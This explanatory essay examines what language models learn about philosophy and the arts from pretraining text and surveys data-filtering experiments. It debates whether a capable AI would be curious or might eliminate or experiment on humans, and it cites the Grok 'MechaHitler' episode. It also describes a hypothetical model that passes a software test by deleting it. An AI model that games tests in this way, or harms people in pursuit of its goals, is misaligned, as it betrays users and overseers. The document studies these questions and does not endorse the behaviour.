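A model can predict what Kantians write without being a Kantian. Yudkowsky compares the predictor to an actress who plays someone by guessing which errors that person would make, without being prone to them herself. The model's loss falls if it expects Kant to condemn a lie and John Stuart Mill to weigh the consequences. A model that leaned towards Kant on every page would predict Mill less well, and its loss would rise by one bit each time it gave Mill's next word a probability of 1/4 instead of 1/2. Pretraining therefore encourages the model to learn both moral theories but gives it no reason to adopt either. Whether it would come to care about them is a separate question.

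Text also leaves out much of what the arts and psychology are about. A model can learn from thousands of descriptions that Rembrandt's late self-portraits have thick paint and tired eyes. But if two paintings have the same description, the model can't reduce its loss by telling them apart. Anything that critics never describe, and that never affects their choice of words, has no effect on training.

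Grief is a harder case, because people write about it so much. From memoirs and letters, a model can learn that a widower may keep setting the table for two and may be angry with the friend who tells him to stop. It can predict what he will write next, perhaps better than the friend could. But training loss measures only how well the model predicts words, so a low loss on a thousand memoirs wouldn't show whether the model knows what grief is like, or whether it can know what anything is like.

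### Images and sound

Training on images fills part of this gap. Shukor and colleagues found that the same kind of formula predicts the loss of models trained on mixtures of text, captioned images and web documents with pictures. The sum over subjects still applies, with each kind of data added as another term.

What a model learns from a painting depends largely on what it has to predict. If it sees the painting but predicts only the caption, it gains from recognising what captions mention, such as the sitter and the hat. Shukor and colleagues also trained vision models to predict the images themselves. For these models, composition and brushwork affect the loss directly, whether or not anyone has written about them.

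The same reasoning should apply to sound. A model would better predict the next moment of a recording of the *Well-Tempered Clavier* if it learned which chords tend to follow which and when a fugue's theme is about to return. Learning the room's echo and the tape's hiss would also help, and these may account for much more of the model's prediction error than the harmony does.

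## Whether intelligence brings curiosity about human culture

Predicting human text teaches a model what people care about but gives it no reason to care too. Whether a capable AI would turn to philosophy or music unasked, or let them guide its choices, depends on its goals. Most arguments on the subject concern future systems far more capable than people, and many apply however the system learned, even by self-play alone.

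### Musk's claim about a curious AI

When Elon Musk launched the AI company xAI in July 2023, he said he hoped to make a very powerful AI safe by making it "maximally curious". He reasoned that a superintelligence, an AI much smarter than any person, would find humanity "much more interesting than not humanity" (Fortune, 2023). He thought all the planets, moons and asteroids of the solar system together were probably less interesting than people. He preferred this plan to an explicit moral code because someone would have to decide whose morality to use.

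Musk still held this view in 2026. In February he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that an AI trying to understand the universe would want to know where humanity was heading. If it eliminated people, he argued, it would gain a few more robots, all much alike, and lose everything it could have learned from humans. He called this a probability, not a certainty. In an interview with the biographer Walter Isaacson, recorded in August and broadcast in October, he said that a curious system would get far more from a human society spread over several planets than from a dead universe. 虎嗅网's *马斯克最新访谈* (2026) is an edited Chinese translation of the interview.

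He no longer relies on curiosity alone. In an interview released in December, which 虎嗅网 also translated, he said that people should instil values such as freedom of thought and speech in AI. He also praised a proposal to have AI maximise everyone's freedom of action. That is much closer to programming morality than his 2023 plan was.

Patel objected that humans also try to understand the universe but haven't set out to increase the number of chimpanzees. Musk answered that humans have at least given them reserves. Patel then asked why an AI would find people more interesting than whatever it could turn them into. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz similarly argued in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk* that an AI that wanted variety could build the robots all different. He added that the question of where humanity will go is easiest to answer if humanity goes "nowhere".

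These objections to Musk's comparison seem right to me. He compares humanity with rocks, but an AI that wanted as much interest as possible would compare humanity with the best alternative use of the same matter and energy. Even if it found humanity more interesting than that alternative, this would tell us little about its interest in human culture, because it could be fascinated by our immune systems or rush-hour traffic and ignore our paintings.

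### Curiosity as progress in compression

Any prediction about what would interest a machine needs a definition of interest. Schmidhuber (2008), in *Driven by Compression Progress*, offers one that is meant to cover music, art and jokes as well as science. To compress data is to store them in fewer bits by using their regularities. On this theory, data interest an observer for as long as the observer is learning to compress them better. The reward for a stretch of learning is

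r = C(p_old, h) − C(p_new, h)

Here h is everything the system has observed so far, p_old and p_new are its compression methods before and after learning, and C is the number of bits each method needs to store h. The reward is intrinsic because the system earns it for progress, regardless of any outside task.

A listener might hear three recordings of 1,000 notes each, in which every note is one of eight pitches. One recording is random, one is a tune the listener already knows, and one is a new canon, in which a second voice repeats everything the first voice plays. A listener who finds no pattern needs three bits to store each note, or 3,000 bits per recording. The table gives invented but plausible bit counts, which include the bits needed to store any rule the listener has found.

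| Recording | Before listening | After 1 hour | After 2 hours | After 3 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random notes | 3,000 | 3,000 | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| Known tune | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| New canon | 3,000 | 1,520 | 900 | 880 |

The listener earns no reward from the random notes, which have no pattern to learn, or from the known tune, which it has already learned. In the first hour with the canon, it discovers that the second voice copies the first. It no longer needs to store 500 of the notes, and after subtracting the 20 bits needed to store the rule, the reward is 1,480. In the second hour, it notices that the theme keeps returning and earns 620. The third hour earns only 20, and by then the listener would earn more from another piece.

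A system rewarded for surprise alone could listen to random notes indefinitely, because they stay as surprising as ever. Schmidhuber's definition avoids this, and it also fits some ordinary facts about taste, such as that people tire of a song. A joke can work in the same way. The last line seems not to follow, and then the listener notices the second meaning of a word and the story makes sense.

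If an AI had this reward, it would find a good deal to learn in human culture, since composers and novelists fill their works with patterns that take time to find. But other sources could give it more reward. Suppose a program produced an endless supply of number sequences, each with a new hidden rule that the system could find in an hour, saving 2,000 bits. The sequences would give more reward than the canon in the first hour, and would keep giving it after the system had no new patterns left to find in the canon. A system that learned much faster than people would also run out of new patterns in any given symphony much sooner.

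Schmidhuber says this drive motivates infants, pure mathematicians, dancers and comedians, among others, and, since 1990, artificial systems. Researchers built the drive into those systems. The theory therefore predicts what a system with the drive would find interesting, but leaves open whether a system without it would acquire it.

### What calculation could do instead

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think it would not. They make the case in *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They agree that an effective AI must investigate things it doesn't understand. People do this partly because they enjoy it, but an AI could do it by estimating the value of information, which is how much better its decisions would be if it knew more. For information that would settle a question completely, the formula is

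value of information = Σᵢ pᵢ maxₐ U(a, i) − maxₐ Σᵢ pᵢ U(a, i)

Answer i has probability pᵢ, and U(a, i) is how well action a serves the system's goal if answer i is true. The first term is the expected value of U if the system learns the answer before acting, and the second is its expected value if the system acts now.

Imagine an AI whose only goal is to fill a vaccination clinic. It can send one of two letters to several thousand people, and it doesn't know whether they respond more to their neighbours' example or to warnings about their health. It considers the two equally likely. These are the bookings it expects:

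| Choice | If neighbours' example matters more | If health warnings matter more | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letter about neighbours | 400 | 250 | 325 |
| Letter about health | 200 | 350 | 275 |
| Study psychology, then send the better letter | 400 | 350 | 375 |

Without studying, the AI should send the letter about neighbours and expect 325 bookings. If studying psychology would show which letter to send, the AI could expect an average of 375 bookings, 50 more than without studying. If the study uses computing time that could have brought in 5 bookings by other means, the net gain is 45. Spending the same computing time on Emily Dickinson would lose the AI 5 bookings, assuming that nothing in her poems would change which letter it sends.

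Suppose the AI's intelligence stays the same, but its goal is now to get as many poems as possible into a certain magazine. It will submit 20, either all rhymed or all unrhymed. The editors will take 8 if the poems are the kind they prefer and 2 if they aren't, and the AI has no idea which kind that is. It can expect 5 acceptances if it guesses and 8 if it first reads the back issues. Reading poetry therefore adds 3 expected acceptances, while research on vaccination letters now adds none.

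In both cases the AI's reading is instrumental, a means to something else. Once the AI knows the editors' taste, it has no reason to read another issue. To keep reading, it would need some further use for poetry or a terminal interest in it, which is an interest in poetry for its own sake.

The clinic example makes the case against poetry look stronger than it is, because it involves only one decision. A system with a long future can't know what will turn out to be useful. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a capable AI to allow for this by looking into minor oddities whenever that takes little effort, since it would have learned from experience that some of them prove useful. Suppose the clinic's AI would lose a hundredth of a booking by reading all of Dickinson, and there was one chance in 10,000 that this would someday bring in 1,000 more bookings. The expected gain is a tenth of a booking, ten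 times the loss, so it should read her. An AI that reads very quickly might therefore learn the whole of human literature without any taste for it. The argument against a curiosity drive is consistent with wide knowledge of the arts, and only counts against expecting the system to keep going back to them.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that such an AI would not choose to become curious, even after learning how much people enjoy it. They imagine an AI that wants only to make titanium cubes. It correctly predicts that if it changed itself to pursue happiness, it would be glad of the change afterwards. But it declines because it would then make fewer cubes, and it judges the change by its current goal. They compare adding a pleasure in discovery to taking a drug that makes you delight in opening car doors, which you already open when you need to get in.

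They treat boredom in the same way. An AI that wanted to eat the tastiest possible cheesecake might spend a million years and a whole galaxy's resources trying new recipes, and then eat the best one forever without getting bored. By the same reasoning, an AI could search all of music for whatever served its purposes and then stop listening.

One reader raised a strong objection to an earlier essay on the same theme, *A mind needn't be curious to reap the benefits of curiosity*. The reader wrote that a superintelligence might be able to plan its investigations without being driven by curiosity, but it has to become a superintelligence first. Rewarding curiosity is an effective way to train a system that learns by free self-play, so developers may well build curiosity in. Another commenter thought even that might be unnecessary. Animals need curiosity because each one starts from scratch and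 has a single lifetime to learn, whereas copies of an AI can pool their experience, with a few testing each hypothesis exhaustively and the rest learning from the results. They can also learn from the enormous record of what people have already tried.

The answer may not depend only on which of them is right about training. Yudkowsky and Soares expect that even an AI that began with a curiosity drive might replace it with a more efficient calculation. This claim seems weaker than the rest of their case. The cube-maker refuses to change its goals because the change would mean fewer cubes. An AI that wanted discovery for its own sake would have the same reason to keep that goal.

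### Being interesting to a machine

Curiosity about people could lead an AI to harm them. In *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (Astral Codex Ten, 2023), the blogger Scott Alexander observed that many scientists are curious about fruit flies, and that this usually harms the flies. An AI might find suffering as interesting as happiness, or keep half of humanity happy and the other half miserable as a control group. It might dissect a few thousand people to learn the general principles, then run simulations instead. Scientists have kept colonies of contented rats, but they went back to other experiments once they had seen what happened.

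Alexander jokingly imagines that the most complex and unpredictable thing about us is how our fingerprints form, while our cuisines follow in a dull way from a few taste receptors. A curious AI might then grow trillions of fingers in vats and feed everyone sludge. The example shows that Musk's claim assumes an AI would find the same things interesting as we do. Schmidhuber's theory doesn't support that assumption, because how much an observer can learn from something depends on what the observer already knows and how it learns.

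Alexander also objects that nobody could make an AI curious in exactly the intended sense. Developers would have to reward it for acting curious, and many different goals would produce the same behaviour in training. A system that explored lost Mayan cities and sent probes to Neptune might have the goal of knowing the position of every atom in the solar system, and an empty solar system would serve that goal best. If it judged interest by a formal measure of complexity, it might prefer random noise to people. Schmidhuber's reward rules out noise, as the recordings showed, but a system with that reward could still prefer an endless supply of number puzzles to people.

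xAI's own model, Grok, offers some evidence that developers struggle to instil the traits they want. Yudkowsky and Soares recount in *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book* that xAI told Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated, and the model later called itself "MechaHitler" and made antisemitic accusations. This isn't a direct test of whether training could instil curiosity, because the failure involved a written instruction to a chatbot that had learned from human text and rewards. But it does show that a short description of a virtue can leave a lot of room for behaviour its author didn't want.

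Alexander preferred to make AI follow orders first. People could then order it to be curious and tell it to stop if it started vivisecting anyone, whereas an AI that began with curiosity as its goal would have no reason to obey.

### Knowing human values and caring about them

Much of this disagreement rests on a claim that the philosopher Nick Bostrom named the orthogonality thesis in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). The claim is that almost any level of intelligence could, in principle, be combined with almost any final goal. Intelligence here means skill at predicting, planning and finding ways to achieve a goal. If the thesis is true, an AI could understand everything about Mozart while its only final goal was to make titanium cubes.

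Some moral philosophers would object that nobody can fully grasp that an act is wrong without feeling some pull to avoid it. If so, an AI that fully understood ethics would be at least slightly moved by it. Bostrom's definition is compatible with this, since a system could plan superbly without understanding ethics in this sense. Similarly, a listener who can predict every critic's verdict on a string quartet but has never enjoyed one arguably doesn't fully understand music. But this makes enjoyment part of the definition of understanding, and a system could still have the other parts.

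The orthogonality thesis is about which minds are possible. It refutes the claim that intelligence guarantees an interest in culture, but it is not an estimate of how often training would produce that interest.

Rob Bensinger's *The Genie Knows, but Doesn't Care* (2013) applies the same distinction to AI safety. Some people had argued that a superintelligence told to make us happy would be too smart to misunderstand and, say, wire up our brains' pleasure centres. Bensinger replied that it would know we didn't mean that, but this knowledge would affect its actions only if its goal already referred to what we meant. Developers would have to give it that goal before it was smart enough to help them.

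Then language models became good at describing what people value. In *Evaluating the Historical Value Misspecification Argument* (2023), Matthew Barnett pointed out that GPT-4 could judge everyday moral situations sensibly. He argued that this was important evidence because, as he read them, writers such as Yudkowsky, Soares and Bensinger had treated specifying human values in a form a machine could use as a large part of the problem. In his view, a model that could answer questions about those values went a long way towards specifying them. The three replied that they had always expected a capable AI to understand human values, and that the hard part was getting it to care about them.

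That exchange was partly about whether an AI's knowledge of human values makes it easier to get the AI to care about them. Alexander had suggested that it might a few months before, when he imagined a constitution that told an AI to be moral according to the concept of morality "as contained in human literature". Developers now do something comparable. The Apertus team, for example, had a judge model criticise replies against a written charter, which it could do only because it had learned from human text what words such as "honest" mean.

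A model trained this way might come to value honesty, or it might learn what satisfies the judge. Its behavior would look the same either way in most ordinary conversations. So Barnett seems right that knowledge of human values helps specify a goal, and his critics seem right that this knowledge doesn't show which goal a trained system ends up with.

Patel gave Musk a human example of the problem. Physicists in Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union rigorously sought the truth about physics, and some of them made those governments more powerful. Musk replied that someone stuck in a system needn't believe in it. That may excuse some of the physicists, but it doesn't answer Patel's point that you can't infer much about whose side a person or an AI will be on from their truthfulness about physics.

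### What human text might pass on

Unlike the cube-maker, today's language models learned from human writing before anyone trained them on rewards, which could make them an exception to the argument. Yudkowsky and Soares partly allow for this, writing that language models may "get some instrumental strategies mixed into their terminal values", as happened to humans. Evolution favoured ancestors who explored because exploring helped them survive, and their descendants now explore caves for fun. An AI rewarded for exploring early in training might likewise come to want to explore for its own sake. But Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that the result would look much like human curiosity.

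John David Pressman is more hopeful. In *Varieties of Doom* (2025), he asks whether AI systems that succeeded humanity would want to have fun, get bored and care about one another, and mostly answers yes. Joe Carlsmith's *How Human-Like Do Safe AI Motivations Need to Be?* (2025) raises a different doubt about the pessimistic case, arguing that an AI could be safe even if its motives were quite unlike ours. If Carlsmith is right, an AI could be safe without having any interest in human culture.

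Yudkowsky and Soares argue against the idea of inheritance, writing that "a predictor of birds does not become a bird". This is true, but a bird predictor only makes predictions, whereas developers have a language model write as one particular character, a helpful assistant, using what it learned from human authors. Those authors had tastes and enthusiasms as well as expertise. Training a model to explain things patiently may also strengthen other traits that usually go with patient explanation in human writing, such as liking a good question.

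Musk relies on a similar mechanism. According to 虎嗅网's summary of the Isaacson interview, he fears that an AI that learns from many stories of machines destroying humanity could take on their hostility. If such stories can shape an AI's dispositions, novels like *Middlemarch* presumably can too. An AI's interest in culture would then come from what it had read, and a system that learned only by self-play would not have it.

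Even then, a human-like disposition might not last. A language model that trains for a long time on checkable problems gets no reward for a digression on George Eliot, and it may lose reward if the digression takes up space it needed for the answer. Later sections describe experiments on how much of the disposition survives such training.

### Whether competition would leave room for art

An AI that did care about music might still lose out to one that didn't. In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), Bostrom worried that under unrestrained competition, beings that devoted resources to art, play, humour or friendship for their own sake would lose ground to beings that devoted everything to growth.

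A small difference in growth rates would be enough to leave AI systems that spend on culture with a tiny share of resources. Suppose two groups of AI systems begin with equal resources. One reinvests all its income and grows by 10% a year, while the other spends a tenth of its income on music and grows by 9%. The musical group owns about 29% of the total after 100 years and 1% after 500. It has more music than ever because its own resources have kept growing, but it has very little influence over how the rest is used.

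Art is sometimes useful because a difficult performance can demonstrate skill, and people hire, befriend and marry one another partly on such evidence. Bostrom doubted that this usefulness would preserve art, because advanced beings might find more efficient and reliable ways to prove their abilities. An AI that could let a potential partner inspect its code, for example, wouldn't need to demonstrate its skill through art.

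The argument depends on competition being severe and lasting. A group with no rivals could devote as many resources as it liked to music, and Bostrom thought a single worldwide authority might be needed to keep competition from removing what people value. The result also depends on who controls the resources. As long as AI systems compete for human customers, a system that writes well about music has an advantage, even if it does so only to attract them.

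### Observations that could decide between the views

Broad reading alone wouldn't show that an AI was curious, since a calculating one would also read widely if reading took little effort. The two kinds of AI should behave differently once reading stops being useful. Researchers could train a system entirely by self-play, with no reward for novelty, and then give it a library in which the art books had no bearing on its tasks and each page it read slightly reduced its reward. If it reads only when it expects the information to be useful, it should sample a few books and stop. If many such systems kept returning to the art books despite the lost reward, that would be strong evidence that intelligence brings curiosity about culture. A system built with a reward like Schmidhuber's couldn't provide that evidence, because the reward would be the obvious source of its curiosity.

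Researchers could test whether AI systems inherit an interest in philosophy from human writing by comparing systems that differ only in whether they first learned from it. If the interest appeared only after training on human text, that would support Pressman's expectation. If it disappeared when developers gave the assistant a different character, it would depend more on the assistant's character than on the text as a whole. If it faded during long training on checkable problems, that would favour Yudkowsky and Soares, who expect such drives to give way to more efficient methods.

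Whether a system cares about what it knows is best tested in cases where it can benefit by ignoring that knowledge. For example, a model might discover that it can pass a software test by deleting it, and also be able to explain why its users would object. If models that understood ethics better took such shortcuts less often, without any extra training in honesty, then knowledge would seem to bring some caring with it. If they took the shortcuts just as often and only gave better explanations, they would resemble Bensinger's genie, which knows what people want but doesn't care.

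Testing Bostrom's worry would require evidence over a longer period from many systems that competed for resources and could decide for themselves how to spend them. The worry would gain support if the share they spent on art that earned nothing kept shrinking as competition increased, and lose support if systems that spent freely on such art stayed competitive.

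## Experiments that change the training texts and measure knowledge

In most of the experiments below, researchers changed a model's training texts and then tested its knowledge, not its interests or values. The models are text predictors, and most had not undergone any post-training.

### When a fact is too rare to learn

Gu and colleagues tested their theory of limited capacity, discussed earlier, using biographies of invented people. Each biography gave a birth date, birth city, university, degree subject and employer, all picked at random so that a model could learn them only from the training text. They varied the wording each time a biography appeared, mixed the biographies with ordinary web text, and trained models with 14 million to 6.9 billion weights. To test a fact, they gave the model the beginning of a sentence, such as "Gracie Tessa Howell's birthplace is", and accepted only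 the exact answer.

These are the results for a model with 70 million weights and 320,000 biographies, averaged over three training runs:

| Biographies' share of the training text | Facts recalled |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.4% |
| 20% | 0.4% |
| 25% | 0.8% |
| 30% | 7.3% |
| 35% | 27.5% |
| 40% | 40.4% |
| 45% | 58.1% |

Below a share of about 30%, the model learned almost nothing, although it was trained on each biography at least a hundred times. At a share of 20%, its recall stayed near zero even when Gu and colleagues trained it sixteen times as long, going through each biography about 3,000 times. A model with 410 million weights, trained on four times as many biographies, recalled almost nothing at a share of 30% and about 80% at a share of 40%. When the researchers held the share fixed and made the model larger, recall also jumped, from near zero to more than 60%.

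Technical skills have such thresholds too. Gu and colleagues took a collection of mathematical web pages, replaced every page containing the word "slope" with worked examples of calculating the slope between two points, and mixed the collection with web text. Small models learned the calculation only once the collection's share of the mixture passed a certain level. Above that level, a model with 70 million weights solved 60% of new problems after seeing fewer than 5% of the possible ones, so it must have learned the method.

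### A subject with half a per cent of the text

Suppose philosophy makes up 0.5% of a corpus and consists, like the biographies, of 1.6 million separate facts that all appear equally often. In the theory of Gu and colleagues, the smallest model that learns such facts has a size proportional to

((1 − r)/r)^(1/(α+1))

where r is the subject's share. They predicted a value of 1.28 for α+1 and measured 1.15. The model with 70 million weights began to learn at a share of about 30%, when there were 0.43 tokens of biography for each token of other text. At 0.5% there are 0.005, which is 85 times fewer. A model would therefore need 32 to 47 times as many weights, or roughly 2 to 3 billion.

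The number of facts matters as much as the share. If the same half per cent covered 16 million facts, each would appear a tenth as often, and a model would need about 13 to 25 billion weights to learn them. By this estimate, the Apertus model with 8 billion weights would learn almost none of them, and the one with 70 billion would learn most.

Real facts are not equally common, though. Kant's categorical imperative might take up a thousandth of everything written about philosophy. It would then appear about nineteen times as often as a biographical fact at the 30% threshold, so even the model with 70 million weights should learn that the idea was Kant's.

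Gu and colleagues propose two remedies that make each fact more frequent without giving the subject a larger share of the training texts. One is to discard some of the texts on the subject. With all 1.28 million biographies, the model with 410 million weights recalled almost none of the facts. It recalled 23.5% when they kept a quarter of the biographies and 39.8% when they kept 56%, but almost none when they kept 62.5%.

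The other remedy is to add shortened versions of the texts. Researchers supplemented real Wikipedia biographies with lines containing only a name, a birth date and an occupation. When these lines were a tenth as long as the original biographies, the model learned four times as many facts, and at three tenths it learned twenty times as many. A developer could do the same for philosophy with lines such as "Leibniz, monads, 1714". The model would probably learn who held which doctrine, but it wouldn't learn why they held it.

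### How philosophy differs from invented biographies

Nothing in the training text except her biography helps a model guess where Gracie Tessa Howell was born. The theory assumes this by treating the biographies and the web text as having no information in common. Philosophy, by contrast, draws on skills that a model also learns from other writing. Gu and colleagues accept that a varied source such as Wikipedia may show no single sharp threshold.

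*Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?* (2026) reports that a model with a billion weights learned new material better when its training also included related knowledge. Text about the context mostly improved its recall of facts, while text about the prerequisites mostly improved its inferences. But the extra text did not consistently help more than the same number of tokens of paraphrases of the new material.

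A model's recall of a particular fact seems to depend mostly on the passages that state it. In *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (2026), removing a similar amount of other text barely changed recall if the evidence for the facts stayed in. The biographies are therefore a reasonable stand-in for the dates, titles and doctrines of philosophy, but a poor one for its arguments, which a model can partly reconstruct from other texts.

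### Removing a whole subject

Some early experiments removed entire sources. In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre and colleagues (2023) compared models with 1.5 billion weights and found that books and varied web text were useful for a broad range of tasks. More recent experiments remove a subject wherever it appears, usually to test whether developers can keep dangerous knowledge out of a model.

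In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed text related to biological weapons from the training data of models with 6.9 billion weights. Their stronger filter dropped any document that contained at least two terms from a list, which removed 8.4% of the documents in the main training phase and 9.4% in the last. They trained on slightly more of the remaining text to keep the total at 550 billion tokens.

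Multiple-choice questions were a poor test of the models' knowledge. On the standard test for this subject, anyone who always picks the longest of the four answers scores 46%. O'Brien and colleagues therefore also measured the probability the model assigned to each answer without showing it the alternatives. On these questions the filtered model did no better than chance. Filtering did not appear to lower its score on 53 other exam subjects, including law, history and philosophy.

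The filtered model still did well on questions about the missing knowledge when it was given a passage containing the answer. A model never trained on Hume could presumably also answer questions about a page of Hume, but it would have no basis for bringing up Hume without that page.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered medicine out of the training data of models with between 61 million and 1.8 billion weights. They compared removing whole documents with removing only the medical tokens inside them. Removing documents worsened the largest model's prediction of medical text as much as cutting its training compute to a thirtieth would, and removing tokens worsened it as much as cutting the compute to less than a seven-thousandth. The filtered models scored near chance on two medical exams, with no noticeable loss in biology, the other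 sciences or non-scientific subjects.

That large difference suggests that a model learns a good deal from passing mentions. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, an early language model, learned some basic French from phrases quoted in English documents. If a developer removed every philosophy book and every page about philosophy, the remaining texts, such as speeches and sports columns, would still mention Socrates and Nietzsche.

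None of these experiments removed philosophy or literature, which would be harder to separate from the rest of the training texts. A list of terms can identify most documents about virology, but filtering out texts that contain "duty", "freedom" or "beauty" would also remove customs regulations, mobile phone contracts and shampoo advertisements.

### What a model can work out without examples

Marosi and Antal (November 2026), in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, measured how much of a missing skill a model learns from the rest of its training data. They began with chess, where a player whose king is under attack, or in check, must deal with the attack at once. They trained models only on games in which nobody gave check, then showed them the first check in each of a set of new games. Among the legal replies, the models gave the highest probability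 to the one the player actually chose in 65% to 68% of games, compared with 68% to 71% for models trained on ordinary games.

This measure counts only legal replies, so it hides what the models failed to learn. Marosi and Antal trained another model that saw checks but wasn't trained to predict the replies. It gave about half of its probability to moves that would have been legal if the king were safe, while a fully trained model gave these moves 2%. The model had learned a lot from the rest of chess about which replies were good, but much less about the rule that a player must respond to check.

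They then left out whole subjects, training twelve models with 20 million to 300 million weights on text without documents on astronomy, in Chinese or about the programming language Rust. Later they put the documents back. In eleven cases, the model recovered half of its lost accuracy after reading 1.9% to 7.5% of the amount of text on the subject that it would have needed from the start. A model with 7 billion weights, trained on 3% of the usual amount of Rust, predicted Rust terms with 52% accuracy, against 76% for an unfiltered model. It recovered half of that difference with 2.1% of the text.

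A control experiment suggests that general training text had prepared the model to learn true answers in particular, rather than to learn anything faster. Marosi and Antal withheld training on the capitals of countries from another model with 7 billion weights, then taught it either the real capitals or a scrambled list. By the end of its training, the model needed twelve times as much text to learn the scrambled list as the real one. A new model needed only 1.3 times as much.

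O'Brien and colleagues, by contrast, found that their filtered model still lacked knowledge of the missing subject after further training on 300 million tokens about it. The results differ partly because the amount of further training differed. Those tokens equaled 0.055% of the model's pretraining data, whereas the Rust model's further training made up as much as 13% of its total. A model trained only on technical text might therefore know little philosophy but still learn it quickly if someone trained it on philosophy books.

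### What code does to other knowledge

Developers often add code to the training texts in the hope that it will improve reasoning in general, and earlier experiments supported this. According to *What Really Improves Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhao, Fang and colleagues, 2026), Aryabumi and colleagues got the best overall results with about 25% code, and found that more than 75% code badly damaged performance on tasks that depend on knowledge.

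Zhao and colleagues doubt that the code itself was responsible. They divided 10 trillion tokens into seven kinds of text, separating standalone programs from text that mixes code with explanation. They then removed only the programs and replaced them with more of everything else. The model trained without programs was worse at programming but better at difficult mathematics and at tasks that depend on knowledge. Including the programs lowered mathematics scores by 14.38% overall.

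The researchers conclude that the earlier gains came largely from text in which people work through a problem in words, code and symbols together. If they are right, some of the gains that developers attribute to code came from people's explanations of it.

Training on one technical subject can also lower scores in another. When Zhao and colleagues included mathematics, scores on competitive programming rose by as much as 37.11%, but scores on reasoning about code fell by as much as 17.30%. Both figures depend on what the mathematics replaced, since the total amount of text stayed the same.

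*The Magic Correlations* (2026) compares models with a billion weights trained on 25%, 35% and 45% code. More code went with lower scores on HellaSwag and PIQA, two tests of common sense about everyday physical situations (correlations of −0.94 and −0.77), and with higher scores on a test of social reasoning (0.51). Three proportions are very few for a correlation, and 0.51 is weak evidence that code teaches anything about people. The loss of physical common sense is more believable because Zhao and colleagues also found that code lowered scores on both tests.

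### A model of science and a model of the humanities

Two teams have gone much further and trained models almost entirely on one kind of text. *Galactica* (Taylor, Kardas and colleagues, 2022) describes a model that Meta trained for science. Its corpus had 106 billion tokens, of which 83% came from scientific papers and only 1% from general web pages. The rest included code, encyclopedias, chemical formulas and protein sequences. The team chose this material deliberately, objecting that half of the training text for PaLM, a Google model, was social media conversation, which they thought might be of little use for science.

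Galactica did well in its field for its time. The largest version, with 120 billion weights, solved 20.4% of the problems in a hard mathematics test, while PaLM solved 8.8% with 4.5 times as many weights. More surprisingly, Galactica also beat two general models, BLOOM and OPT-175B, on BIG-bench, a broad collection of language and reasoning tasks. Training on scientific text clearly left it able to handle ordinary language. But an overall score on BIG-bench doesn't show whether it could follow a quarrel in a novel, and its training texts included very little of the conversation from which a model might learn to do that.

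*SHARE* (Gonçalves, de Jager and colleagues, 2026) describes the reverse case, a family of models trained only on text from the social sciences and humanities. The text comes from Wikipedia, academic publications and old books from Project Gutenberg. The subjects include philosophy, psychology, history, law, music and fine art, but the Project Gutenberg selection leaves out literature, including novels.

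To test it, Gonçalves and colleagues took 275 recent abstracts from eleven fields and asked models to choose between two words that fit the grammar equally well, such as "positive" and "negative". These are the scores, corrected for how common each word is:

| Model | Weights | Training tokens | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 (general) | 14 billion | 9.8 trillion | 81.8% |
| SHARE | 14 billion | 96 billion | 79.6% |
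| OLMo-2, early in training (general) | 13 billion | 168 billion | 73.8% |
| SHARE | 4 billion | 28 billion | 66.2% |
| Pythia (general) | 12 billion | 300 billion | 61.5% |

The larger SHARE model came close to Phi-4's score after training on about a hundredth as much text, when only 15% of its planned training was complete. With 275 questions, chance alone could easily explain their two-percentage-point difference. The test also suits some fields better than others. Whether social media use has a positive or negative correlation with well-being is a typical question in psychology, but few arguments in metaphysics depend on a word like "positive" or "negative".

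SHARE was weaker outside its field when Gonçalves and colleagues measured how well it predicted abstracts from Erasmus University Rotterdam. Phi-4 generally predicted the abstracts better, but its lead was smaller in art, education and sociology than in biology, engineering and medicine. The researchers did not use MMLU, the multiple-choice exam, because they had deliberately left its format and much of its content out of the training text, so they have no measure of how badly SHARE would do at algebra.

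Galactica and SHARE differ in size, date and the tests they were given, so the comparison is uneven. Still, both did best on the kind of text they were trained on, and neither result suggests that science is easier for a language model to learn than the humanities.

### Literature early, science late

Models may also draw on different subjects at different points in training. In *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining*, Nishida, Kiyomaru and colleagues (2026) studied 18 training runs of models with 70 million to 12 billion weights. They left the training text unchanged and used saved copies of each model to estimate how much each passage had moved the model towards its final state.

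Their measure treats a model's weights as coordinates. If θ is the model's current position, θ* its final position and Δ the step that training takes, the contribution of that step is the amount by which it reduces the squared distance to the end:

‖θ* − θ‖² − ‖θ* − (θ + Δ)‖²

For example, a model with only two weights might begin at (0, 0) and finish at (3, 4). The squared distance between those points is 25. A passage that moves the model to (0, 1) reduces the squared distance to 18 and so contributes 7. One that moves it to (1, 0) reduces the squared distance to 20 and contributes 5. One that moves it to (−1, 0) increases the squared distance to 32 and contributes −7.

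Nishida and colleagues sorted passages into 26 subjects, sampled 100 from each at every stage, and looked at the 5% that contributed most and the 5% that contributed least. In the first half of training, passages on science and computers were especially common among the lowest contributors. Later, they made up less of that group and literature made up more, while science and technology became more common among the highest contributors. This pattern was broadly the same across model sizes. It fits the finding, described earlier, that models improve at predicting books before code.

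When Nishida and colleagues measured how much passages helped the model predict particular subjects, the shift from literature to science did not consistently appear. The shift does not establish that models stop learning from literature. A passage can change a model's weights a lot without teaching it much that a test would detect. The final position also depends on the whole mixture, so the same novel would score differently in a different mixture.

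Nishida and colleagues think their results lend some support to adding mathematics and code late in pretraining. Qin and colleagues, who made more than 200 controlled comparisons while developing daVinci-LLM, found that models' improvement levels off at different rates in different subjects. But neither result shows that literature can be removed from the later stages without any loss. Finding out would require training two models that differ only in whether those stages include literature, and testing both on literature.

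### From small models to large ones

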